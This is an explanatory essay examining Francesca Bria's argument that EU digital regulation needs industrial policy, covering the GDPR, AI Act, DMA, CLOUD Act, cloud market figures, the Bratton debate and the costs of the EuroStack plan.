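# Francesca Bria on EU digital regulation and industrial policy

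## Bria, the EU's digital laws and Europe's dependence on foreign technology

Francesca Bria (born 1977) is an Italian innovation economist who works on digital sovereignty, the ability of a society to decide which technology it uses and on what terms. The European Union has laws on personal data, the largest online platforms and artificial intelligence. Bria supports these laws and wants the EU to enforce them, but argues that they cannot give Europeans control over technology that comes mostly from American and Asian companies unless governments also adopt an industrial policy. Such a policy would use public money, purchasing and rules to build up chosen industries. Judging this argument requires knowing what the laws oblige companies to do and how dependent Europe is on foreign technology. That dependence is harder to assess than it seems, because people who cite the most quoted figure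 in the debate misunderstand what it measures.

### From Barcelona to the EuroStack

In 2016 Ada Colau, then mayor of Barcelona, appointed Bria the city's chief technology officer. Large suppliers were selling municipalities the "smart city", a package of sensors and software that the supplier ran. Bria recalls in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* that Barcelona rejected this model. The city rewrote its purchasing rules to favour open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and to prevent suppliers from controlling the data. It adopted the principle "Public Money? Public Code!", meaning that taxpayer-funded software should be open to the public. It also launched Decidim, an online platform where residents propose and debate city policy. Bria writes that 70% of city decisions came from citizen deliberation, but the essay gives no source for this remarkable figure.

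A city can influence the technology industry through what it buys, even though it cannot legislate for it. Bria's later proposals apply this idea to Europe as a whole.

According to DLD's *Meet the EuroStack*, Bria next led the Italian National Innovation Fund, from early 2020 to the end of 2023. The fund puts state-backed venture capital into young companies. Bria's account of those years includes the complaint that successful European start-ups turn to American investors and often move to Silicon Valley.

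The EuroStack report of February 2025, commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, combines both strands. Engineers use "the stack" to mean the layers that digital services rest on: raw materials, chips, networks, cloud, software, data and AI. In *EuroStack*, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) propose European capacity at every layer, with €300 billion of investment over ten years. But they call complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor desirable".

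Two short books followed in 2026. In *The EuroStack*, an essay in the Berggruen Institute's Tre Oci series, Bria widens the argument to energy supply, critical materials and the retention of scientists. *Cómo construir la soberanía digital europea* ("How to build European digital sovereignty"), from the Spanish publisher Anagrama, makes the political case. According to the summary in InfoEUROPA's notice of the book (2026), depending on others for the infrastructure of schools, hospitals and governments is a political reality, not just a technical detail.

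A second effort also uses the name EuroStack. In September 2024 Bria, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, organised a conference on the EuroStack idea at the European Parliament. In January 2025 a group of industry figures around Caffarra published a separate pitch, and more than 80 organisations signed the group's letter. Bria's report came out a month later, with Caffarra among its listed reviewers. That spring Caffarra was contesting an attempt by Sebastiano Toffaletti, a lobbyist for small technology firms and a contributor to Bria's report, to register EuroStack as a trademark.

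CEPA's *EuroStack how Europe can compete in tech* contains the verdict that "None of it has worked," referring to fifteen years of European antitrust and regulation. That is not Bria's view, as she blames weak enforcement and missing industrial policy. The Berggruen Institute describes her report as the blueprint behind a coalition of over 250 companies, but signing up to the EuroStack name does not mean a company endorses the report's whole programme.

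### What the three EU laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to process personal data. It must stick to the purpose it stated, keep no more data than it needs, and let people see, correct and in many cases delete what it holds about them. The law applies to companies and public bodies, including companies abroad that sell to people in the EU or track their behaviour. National data protection authorities enforce it. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, so the Irish regulator oversees many American platforms. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not create European cloud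 providers, and a hospital can comply with it while keeping its records on Amazon's servers.

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses, including social scoring. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and places lighter duties on organisations that use one. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The top fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The duties take effect in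 stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay some of them. The Act also requires member states to set up "sandboxes", where firms can try out systems under supervision, but it does little else to help anyone build a model and doesn't supply the chips, electricity or money needed.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers far fewer companies. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid. A company usually qualifies by having at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' or combine personal data across its services without users' consent, and it must let users install other companies' app stores. The Commission alone enforces the DMA and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its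 worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeat offences.

The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the DMA's size test. It has taken a preliminary step toward doing so with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* warns that both would then face overlapping rules under the DMA and the EU's Data Act, and that the uncertainty would slow Europe's cloud build-out. If the designation stands, the DMA would cover cloud computing, the part of the stack where Bria sees the greatest dependence. Even then, it could only make it easier for customers to leave. Someone would still have to build the data centres they would move to, and the DMA funds neither those nor chip plants.

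### Why data in Europe can still fall under US law

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018, requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States. The Act settled a dispute that began when American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails from one mailbox, stored on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act.

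A US court's reach therefore depends on who controls the data, not where the server is. If Microsoft in Redmond can instruct its Irish subsidiary to retrieve a file, a US court can order Microsoft to produce it, even if the file is stored in Frankfurt. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

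American providers now sell "sovereign cloud" services with European staff and storage. The European Parliament's *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) concludes that these services only partly reduce the risk, because ownership and legal control stay outside the EU. Encryption can reduce it further if only the customer holds the keys, since the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. However, many cloud services need to read data to process it.

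Bria tends to describe the CLOUD Act more broadly than its text allows. The Noema essay refers to "extraterritorial reach over any data touching U.S. companies". Under the Act, American authorities need legal process for particular data, which for the content of messages normally means a judge's warrant. Mass collection of foreign intelligence falls under a different statute. A provider can also ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is not American and compliance would break the law of a country that has signed a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. Article 48 of the GDPR bars recognition of a foreign court's order unless an international agreement supports it, though it leaves other legal grounds for a transfer open. A provider can therefore face incompatible demands from two legal systems. Bria is still right that European law alone does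 not decide whether American authorities can obtain the data.

### Where the 80% comes from

Bria's best-known figure is that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology, but what the figure covers varies by source. In the EuroStack report it covers "digital infrastructure and technologies", in the DLD interview it covers digital services, and in a talk at the Mozilla Festival in November 2025 (transcribed on SayIt) it covers the technology Europeans use.

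The source cited for the figure also varies. Bria and colleagues cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. In October 2024, in the AI Now Institute's *A Public-Interest Digital Industrial Strategy*, Bria had cited the European Commission's 2024 report on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of targets for 2030. The previous edition, *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023), already put the EU's reliance on other countries at more than 80% for digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That sentence has no footnote, but the next one, on semiconductors, cites Paul Timmers in *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe* (2022), and both sentences follow his text almost word for word. Timmers later co-wrote the EuroStack report, so the figure in that report can be traced back to one of its own authors.

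Timmers gave no separate source for the number but set a chart beside it from *Digital Autonomy?*, a University of Bonn study by Mayer and Lu (2022). The number very probably comes from that study. Its Digital Dependence Index covers the same things as Timmers's sentence and scores 23 countries from 0 (complete self-sufficiency) to 1 (complete dependence). On 2019 data, Italy scored 0.86, France 0.84, Germany 0.82 and Estonia 0.80.

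Germany's score of 0.82 is an average of the share of imports in trade, the market shares of foreign browsers, search engines, operating systems, phones and social networks, and the share of patents that foreign firms own. It does not mean that Germany imports 82% of its technology. An Android phone, for example, counts towards dependence even if its owner pays Google nothing. Trade is the only part that resembles an import share, and it has the lowest average across the 23 countries, 0.68, against 0.88 for infrastructure and 0.92 for patents. The index includes only four EU members and has no separate measure of cloud computing.

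Europe's score does not stand out either. Japan and India also score 0.80, and only Israel, South Korea, China and the United States score lower. In Mayer and Lu's data, nearly every country depends on a few suppliers. They still regard Europe's position as serious because the gap between Europe and the United States, China and South Korea widened over the decade.

The European Parliament has since repeated the number without adding a new measurement. One of its committees did so in 2025, in *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, and the full Parliament did so in a resolution of 22 January 2026, as IAI, the Italian institute of international affairs, reports.

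Newer trade data also suggest that Europe depends on foreign technology, but they don't produce a figure close to 80%. Official statistics gave the EU a digital trade surplus of $145 billion in 2024, according to Vodafone (2026), whose think tank worked with the Bonn researchers on a new analysis. Much of that surplus comes from American companies that book their European business in Ireland. Excluding them, the University of Bonn's *Pinpointing Europe’s Digital Dependencies* (2026) puts the EU's deficit at over $350 billion for 2022 to 2024. This is close to $120 billion a year, roughly in line with the Parliament's estimate of more than €100 billion.

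ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, reads the trade figures differently in *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy*. It finds few critical dependencies outside minerals and energy, and counts the EU as a significant exporter of digital services that other countries cannot easily replace. Part of the disagreement is about whether a Google subsidiary in Dublin is a European exporter. It counts as one in trade statistics, but not for anyone worried about who makes the decisions.

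### Three figures for the cloud

Dependence is easier to document in cloud computing. Bria uses three figures for it, and they count different things.

The 70% market share held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google is the best supported of the figures Bria uses. It measures revenue earned in Europe. "Europe" here includes the United Kingdom, one of the two largest markets, so this is not strictly an EU figure. The EuroStack report, citing the market analysts at Synergy Research Group, gives the share as almost 70% of the market for rented computing infrastructure. Synergy's newer *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) confirms 70% for a wider market that also includes development platforms and privately hosted clouds. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017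 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold.

The Noema essay names no source for its claim that "just 4% of global cloud infrastructure is European-owned", and the figure's origin remains unclear, but data from Synergy Research Group allow a rough check. If European firms took 15% of a European market growing by the expected 24%, they earned about $13 billion at home in 2025, or a little over $3 billion a quarter. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts worldwide spending in the third quarter of that year at $107 billion, so European firms' share would be about 3% before counting any sales outside Europe. The 4% figure is therefore believable as a share of revenue, but revenue data cannot show whether it also holds for ownership of servers and data centres.

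At the Mozilla Festival, Bria said that about 90% of cloud services in Europe are subject to the CLOUD Act. She again gave no source, and no official count seems to exist. If European firms hold 15% of the market, American firms hold less than 85%, since some of the other providers are Asian. The 90% figure is therefore too high if it counts only American providers. But the Act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which may include European providers that do business in the United States. Some European providers also work as partners of American ones. The true share could be above or below 90%, and finding it would require examining providers and contracts one at a time.

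## Why Bria says regulation is not enough, and the claim that regulation caused the problem

Bria uses figures like these to argue that regulation is not enough. She made the argument most fully in autumn 2025, in the Noema essay and in the Mozilla Festival talk of 8 November. Other countries copy Europe's rules, she says, but the systems those rules govern mostly belong to American companies that answer to American law. Whoever controls a system can limit what a rule about it achieves, for instance by withdrawing the service or through the design of the product. She concludes that Europe needs its own cloud services, chips and AI models to back up its laws.

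### Rules for systems that someone else owns

Bria's argument rests mainly on her claim about control, which doesn't depend on any action by Washington. She writes that during the pandemic European governments had to follow protocols dictated by American firms. The best-known case is contact tracing. In spring 2020 Apple and Google let official apps exchange Bluetooth signals in the background only if the apps kept contact records on people's phones. Germany gave up its plan for a central database and adopted the companies' design. France kept its database, and its app ran poorly on iPhones. The two companies had narrowed a choice that belonged to elected governments, but this did not necessarily reduce privacy protection, since many European privacy researchers preferred the companies' design.

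"Regulation is not the problem," Bria writes in the Noema essay. She blames "a lack of enforcement and the absence of an industrial policy at scale". In the Mozilla talk she was harsher about the laws themselves. Asked what is wrong with current regulation, she answered "almost everything", according to SayIt's transcript, arguing that years of EU lawmaking had not moved power away from large companies. She added that Europe was "not really" enforcing its laws, and that rules should make room for alternatives that somebody then builds.

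Weak enforcement and missing industrial policy need different remedies. Regulators can fine platforms whether or not Europe builds data centres. Bria links the two problems because relying on American suppliers exposes Europe to American pressure, which makes it harder to enforce laws that the US government opposes.

Bria describes Europe as "a regulatory leader but infrastructurally dependent", a narrower claim than the phrase "regulatory superpower" suggests. In the Noema exchange, that phrase comes from her opponent, the technology theorist Benjamin Bratton. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, he calls the idea a tempting substitute for real geopolitical strength. The phrase does not appear in Bria's Mozilla talk or in her chapter in *European Digital Independence*, where Bria (2024) hopes that Europe can become more than "merely" a digital regulator. In the policy brief *Digital sovereignty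 and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, Bria (2026) calls regulatory leadership alone "insufficient".

Others reached the same view before Bria or around the same time. The summary of *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, a collection edited by Hobbs (2020), warned that the EU could not keep relying on its regulatory power. The Center for the Governance of Change, at IE University in Spain, uses the term "regulatory superpower" for the role it thinks the EU should outgrow.

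### A hospital on an American cloud

Bria repeatedly mentions hospitals in her warnings, and a hypothetical one shows the limits of the laws. Suppose a hospital in Leipzig keeps its patient records on Microsoft's cloud and runs software there that marks suspicious areas on scans.

The GDPR gives the patients the usual rights of access and correction, as well as special protection for their health data, which the hospital may use only on specific legal grounds. Microsoft may process the records only on the hospital's instructions and must keep them secure. Both must also be able to restore access after a technical failure, which in practice requires backups.

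Under the AI Act, the scan software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Once the high-risk rules apply, the manufacturer has to meet the Act's requirements for such software, and the hospital has to assign trained people to oversee it. The DMA does almost nothing for the hospital because it does not yet bind any cloud service. The EU's Data Act helps more, because since September 2025 it has let cloud customers leave on two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move.

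Suppose an American court orders Microsoft to hand over a patient's file. Microsoft can contest the order, and if it complies without a valid ground under the GDPR, a European regulator can fine it. The threat of a fine gives Microsoft a reason to resist, but the fine itself comes after the disclosure and does not retrieve the file. Encryption would not protect the scans, because the software has to read them.

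An order to stop the service would leave the hospital worse off. None of the three laws requires a provider to keep running a service that its own government has forbidden, and the Data Act's notice period works only if the provider is still operating. A backup in Germany would save the records, but doctors couldn't use them until the hospital found other servers and software. Bria's argument holds in this case, because a legal right to switch suppliers helps only if another supplier has spare capacity. But a tested fallback system would get this hospital through the week, so the case doesn't show that Europe needs its own version of every layer of the stack.

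Bria takes her precedent from the International Criminal Court in The Hague. She writes in the policy brief that Microsoft blocked the email account of the court's prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft acknowledged the disconnection of a sanctioned official but said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The case shows that sanctions can cut off one person's account, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off a whole institution.

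### The order of June 2026

A broader test came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models remained available. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

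The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). European officials then had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after about two and a half weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department also said it could reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

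The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* argues that the order made real the "kill switch" Europeans had feared. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the government apparently wanted the models offline for everyone, and that export control was the only quick legal tool. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order named foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too.

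Christakis is persuasive about the motive, but the treatment did not stay equal. Sobhan reports that about a week before the restrictions ended, the authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Bria's argument also depends less on Washington's motive than on its power. Even if Washington was not thinking about Europe, it cut off an EU agency in an afternoon, and the EU had to seek a remedy through diplomacy.

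The episode is weaker evidence for Bria's warning in the Noema essay that one executive order could cut off the systems running Europe's hospitals and elections. No patient records disappeared, and a clinic using an older Claude model would have noticed nothing. Cutting off cloud storage would also hurt American companies far more than pausing two new models did. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm argues for accepting dependence on these grounds, since the more Europeans buy, the more money American firms would lose from a cut-off and the less likely it becomes. That is reasonable as a tendency, but the order went ahead even though Anthropic described the recalled model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

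### Bratton's case that Europe talked itself out of building

None of this explains how Europe became so dependent. Bratton's answer is that Europeans did it to themselves.

The dispute began at a conference that Bria and the cultural researcher José Luis de Vicente organised at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Bratton joined a panel on the EuroStack with the technology critics Evgeny Morozov and Kate Crawford and the architect Marina Otero Verzier. By his account, he was the only one who argued for building. Crawford told Europe to accept American dominance or refuse AI, and Otero described helping to mobilise resistance to data centres in Chile. Noema then published essays by Bratton and Bria as a debate. *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, by the magazine's editor, Gardels, introduced the debate as more polemical than Noema's usual tone.

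Bratton describes Europe's approach to AI as "regulate first, build later (maybe)". In Bratton's account, working groups, legislative debates and symposia about resistance used up the money and attention that engineers needed. Talent left, and American and Chinese platforms filled the gap, so caution produced the dependence it was meant to prevent. Bratton blames lawmakers, but also a "Critique Industry" of academics and commentators who set so many conditions on energy, labour, privacy and power that hardly any project could meet them. As a result, Bratton writes, the EU "has AI regulation but not much AI to regulate". Bratton would rather Europe spread the use of AI than concentrate on new infrastructure.

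Bratton's main historical evidence is German nuclear power. Protesters in the 1970s feared accidents, and Germany eventually closed its reactors. France kept its reactors and gets roughly 70% of its electricity from them. Bratton writes that German electricity now emits seven times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as French electricity, and that coal causes about 5,500 excess deaths a year in Germany against about 1,000 in France. Germany also came to depend on Russian gas. Refusing a risky technology also had victims, whom nobody had counted in advance. Bratton accepts that Europe may regulate AI according to its values but denies that it has any right to be "insulated from the consequences".

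The general point is good, because people easily overlook what is lost when things never get built. But the comparison explains Europe's position in AI less well. Germany closed working reactors, whereas the EU had no leading cloud or AI industry to close. The AI Act also bans certain uses, not models or data centres. And France built its reactors through a state programme and a state-owned utility, which is the kind of industrial policy Bria wants.

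Bratton's evidence about critics has a similar problem. His most vivid examples of academic hostility to AI come from colleagues at his own university in California, which is home to the world's leading AI companies. The industry has thrived there despite that hostility, so hostile professors presumably can't stop an industry.

### Bria's rival explanation

Bria argues that Europe spent three decades dismantling the capacities it needed. Austerity and the EU's limits on government deficits discouraged public investment. Restrictions on state aid denied companies subsidies that their rivals received. Competition policy stopped European firms from merging into champions while American ones grew into monopolies. The United States meanwhile ignored its own advice. Public bodies such as NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for early research, and military purchasing gave young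 firms a guaranteed customer. Bria points out that the internet, GPS, touchscreens and voice recognition, all used in the iPhone, came from publicly funded research.

She also asks why the Trump administration would threaten European regulators if their laws were so ineffective. This does not answer Bratton, because a law can burden American and European companies at the same time.

The American history is sound, but it explains only part of the gap. Europe also paid for inventions that others turned into businesses, such as the World Wide Web, which came from CERN, the publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva. State-aid law also allows the European Commission to approve subsidies, as it did for Quaero, a search-engine project that France and Germany launched in 2005 to compete with Google. The two governments fell out, Germany started its own programme, Theseus, and both programmes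 had ended by 2013, as Grimm recalls. This attempt at industrial policy for a digital platform failed even though the Commission had approved it.

Bria names no European cloud or platform merger that regulators blocked. The best-known blocked merger, between Siemens and Alstom in 2019, was in the rail industry. Her complaint that Europe was lenient with American firms is easier to support, since the Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014.

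Public money has also been less scarce since the pandemic. Bria notes that the EU's recovery programme exceeded €800 billion, with over 20% of it for digital projects, and asks whether the spending built independent European companies or deepened their dependence. European providers' share of the cloud market has not risen since. A shortage of public money cannot be the only cause if so much of it changed so little, and Bria's doubts suggest that the way governments spent it may be another.

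### Which came first

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act can have created Europe's gap in platforms and cloud computing, because the gap opened before either law applied. Google launched in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and Amazon began renting out storage and computing in 2006. The Commission did not propose the GDPR until 2012, and the law applied only from May 2018. By 2017 European providers held just 29% of their home cloud market. Bratton himself says Europe should have built the EuroStack 15 years ago, which puts the missed chance at around 2010, before the Commission had proposed either law.

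The GDPR could still have widened the gap. European providers' share roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, and the law applied for most of that time. But it also applied to Amazon, and American spending on data centres was enormous in the same years, so the law's effect can't be separated from the effect of that spending by timing alone.

For AI, the events are closer together. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, weeks before Bratton's essay appeared. The French company Mistral started in 2023, during the negotiations. But investors can react to a law before it applies, and the Commission had published its draft in 2021. Grimm reports that American companies hesitate to build their largest data centres in Europe partly because they fear future fines, taxes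 and copyright rules. He also lists high power prices and population density, which have little to do with digital law.

Bratton mentions an estimate by "some economists" that EU rules will cut AI investment by 20% over four years. He does not name them, but the number closely resembles a 2021 forecast by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. That forecast was about a draft law, so it is not evidence of what the law has done.

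On the University of Bonn's index, Japan and India depended on foreign technology almost as much as Germany did in 2019, though neither is subject to EU lawmaking. This counts against the claim that regulation is the main cause of dependence. But Japan has practised industrial policy for decades, so the policy Bria recommends does not guarantee independence.

### What studies of the GDPR found

Economists have measured the GDPR's effects more directly, usually by comparing European firms with similar American ones before and after May 2018. Several of their results go against what the law's defenders claim.

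Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young technology firms in the EU raised less money, in fewer deals, relative to American ones. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that new arrivals fell by half. Since nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, fewer new apps probably also means fewer future successes for users. But the store carries apps from developers everywhere, so the study does not show that European developers lost ground to American ones.

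The evidence on market concentration most directly challenges Bria's defence of the GDPR as a check on large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the use of outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, use of these services fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers and keep Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

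*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence most relevant to cloud computing. Using records from a large cloud provider, the study found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to comparable American firms. Part of that reduction was the intended effect of the GDPR's limits on keeping data. The reduction may also have shrunk the home market for European cloud companies, but Amazon and Microsoft sell in the same market, so it cannot explain why the European share fell.

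These studies measure the marginal effects of one law, mostly within a few years. They do not put a value on the privacy people gained, and they cannot show whether Europe would have a large cloud provider today without the GDPR. But they do show that "regulation is not the problem" is too strong as a general statement, because the GDPR harmed young firms and for a time helped the companies Bria most wants to restrain. Stricter enforcement might have fallen harder on Google and Facebook, as she would expect, but it could also have raised costs for small firms, and none of these studies tests which effect would have been larger.

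## The industrial policy Bria proposes, and whether it could work

Bria proposes the EuroStack to address the limits of law, and the February 2025 report describes it in most detail. Bria and her colleagues divide the stack into seven layers, including one for connected devices between networks and cloud computing. They want European capacity in every layer because a gap in one affects those above it. For example, a European AI model that runs on Amazon's servers depends on Amazon, which depends on chips from Taiwan.

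They also expect growth in one layer to help the others. A larger European cloud company would attract software developers and buy more from its suppliers, which should bring down costs. This is plausible for software but less so for chips, because a European cloud company would still buy its AI processors from Nvidia, as no European company sells comparable ones.

### What the €300 billion would consist of

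The €300 billion is a ten-year target for public and private investment combined. A European Sovereign Tech Fund would start with €10 billion, grow to €150 billion over five years and reach €300 billion after ten. Governments, the European Investment Bank, national development banks and private investors would pay in. The first €10 billion would go to working services that show what European technology can do, chosen through an open competition. After that, the fund would finance growing companies and take stakes in some of them, partly to prevent foreign takeovers. At the Mozilla Festival, Bria was less definite about the final size, saying the fund could grow to €100 billion, or to €300 billion if needed.

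The cost to taxpayers depends on how much private investment the plan attracts. Bria and colleagues point to an earlier EU investment fund that, by the Commission's count, used €35 billion of public money to generate more than €500 billion of investment. At that ratio, €300 billion of investment would require about €21 billion of public money. But the European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the fund's results were overstated, partly because some projects could have been financed from other sources. The fund also invested largely in physical infrastructure, which tends to earn a more predictable income than a cloud company competing with Amazon. If each public euro attracted only two private ones, the public share would be €100 billion.

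The report leaves how to divide the money in detail to a later plan. The sums it gives for particular measures are modest, such as €5 billion for quantum technology by 2030 and €1 billion for shared AI platforms.

### Purchasing, taxes, separation and open source

Bria expects public bodies to become customers of the companies that the fund supports. Under a "Europe-first, comply-or-explain" rule, a public body would buy European technology by default and would have to justify any exception. The report's target is for EU-based providers to receive half of public cloud spending by 2030. In the Mozilla talk, Bria's target was for half of procurement to go to interoperable, open and sovereign technology. The two targets would favour different suppliers, since a European firm with closed software would count towards only the first.

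In the same talk she said that roughly 70% of public spending goes through procurement. That figure is far too high. The European Commission puts public procurement at about 14% of the EU's GDP, and total government spending is about 49%, so procurement accounts for a little under 30% of public spending. The remaining share, which is close to Bria's figure, goes mostly on pensions, benefits, salaries and interest.

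The correction does little damage to her argument, because 14% of GDP is still more than €2 trillion a year. It matters more that the plan would commit so little of this money. Bria and colleagues ask governments to spend €500 million a year on European cloud services for five to seven years. That is less than 1% of the European cloud market, which was worth about $87 billion in 2025, judging by Synergy's market data. The 50% target would do much more, because among public customers it would give European providers over three times their present market share. But public bodies can avoid the target by explaining why they need Microsoft, and many will have good reasons.

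Bria has also promised the revenue from digital taxes to more than one cause. In her essay for the AI Now Institute, she proposes taxing large technology companies where they make profits and collect data, and putting the money into the sovereignty fund. At the Mozilla Festival, she wanted to tax the same companies to pay for housing and education. The amounts are uncertain. When the Commission proposed a 3% tax on digital revenue in 2018, it expected about €5 billion a year. A similar tax would raise more today, but EU tax law needs the agreement of every member state, which the 2018 proposal never got. Some of the cost would fall on Europeans. After France introduced a digital tax, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers.

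Separation would stop one company from controlling both cloud infrastructure and the AI applications that run on it. Google, for example, rents computing power to AI developers while selling its own Gemini models, so it has a reason to favour Gemini. Separate companies would have less reason to discriminate, but both would still be American. The EU also has little power to order a split. The DMA allows structural remedies only against gatekeepers that break its rules systematically, and it does not yet bind any cloud service. Separation is also in tension with the EuroStack report, which recommends European platforms that combine chips, cloud and AI. Bria could answer that those platforms would be open to competitors. In that case, the duty to treat customers equally that she also proposes may matter more than ownership.

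Open source addresses a different problem, which is that suppliers are hard to leave. If a city runs its records on open software, another company can host the same program without the original developer's permission. Bria and colleagues wanted public services to use open source first by 2026, with mandates where necessary, but the year is almost over and the EU has no general mandate. Bria also cites Denmark's move away from Microsoft, although the minister's 2025 announcement concerned the digital ministry's own staff. Munich, however, spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. American companies can host open-source software as well as European ones can, so open source makes it easier to switch to a European supplier but doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

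Bria therefore wants to use the instruments together. The Data Act gives a city the right to leave its cloud provider, a purchasing rule requires it to consider a European one, and the fund helps that provider build enough data centres to serve the city. Bria and colleagues use the GDPR to show what happens when the later steps are missing. They concede that it burdened small companies, and complain that nobody helped European firms sell the privacy-friendly products the law had made room for. The timing is hard to get right, because public bodies will pay more or claim exceptions if the purchasing rule arrives before the data centres, and the data centres may stand empty if they come first.

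### Thirty billion euros a year

Bria defends the cost by comparing it with American spending. She told DLD that €300 billion was "a very small amount", given that Microsoft was investing $80 billion in AI infrastructure in a single year. But her figure covers ten years, so the EuroStack would cost €30 billion a year, compared with roughly €75 billion for Microsoft at the exchange rate of early 2025. One company was spending two and a half times as much on AI infrastructure as Bria wants Europe to spend on all seven layers, which makes her plan look affordable but also too small.

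American spending has grown greatly since then. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Together, the two companies planned to spend more in one year than the EuroStack would in ten. Some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses, and both companies serve the whole world, but neither fact changes the order of magnitude.

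The EU's own plans are smaller still. Xinhua reports in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, to cost about €30 billion. That is as much as the EuroStack would cost in one year, and as much as Amazon and Alphabet together planned to spend in a little over a month. Much of the €30 billion will probably go to Nvidia for chips. Von der Leyen also said that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion, so Bria's estimate, which looked radical in early 2025, is now lower than that of the Commission's president. But the €500 billion is an estimate of need, and the EU has not budgeted it. In its proposal for the EU budget of 2028 to 2034, the Commission set aside about €50 billion for digital technology, around €7 billion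 a year, and governments are still negotiating that budget.

Bria does not think Europe has to match the Americans. In the Noema essay she argues for smaller models that suit European industries, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that good engineering can replace some of the computing power. Her policy brief puts the cost of computing for DeepSeek's R1 model at under $6 million. That figure leaves out the company's earlier research and chip purchases, so it greatly understates what a newcomer would need. Still, a public health service does not need the world's largest model. The annual figures rule out a European Amazon, but Europe could serve much of its public sector, including hospitals and tax offices, for far less than Amazon spends worldwide.

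### The Commission's package of June 2026

The Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US government's order to Anthropic. The package covers semiconductors, AI, cloud and open source, according to the European Parliament's summary of the main bill, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It also covers energy, as Adshead reports in *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle* (2026).

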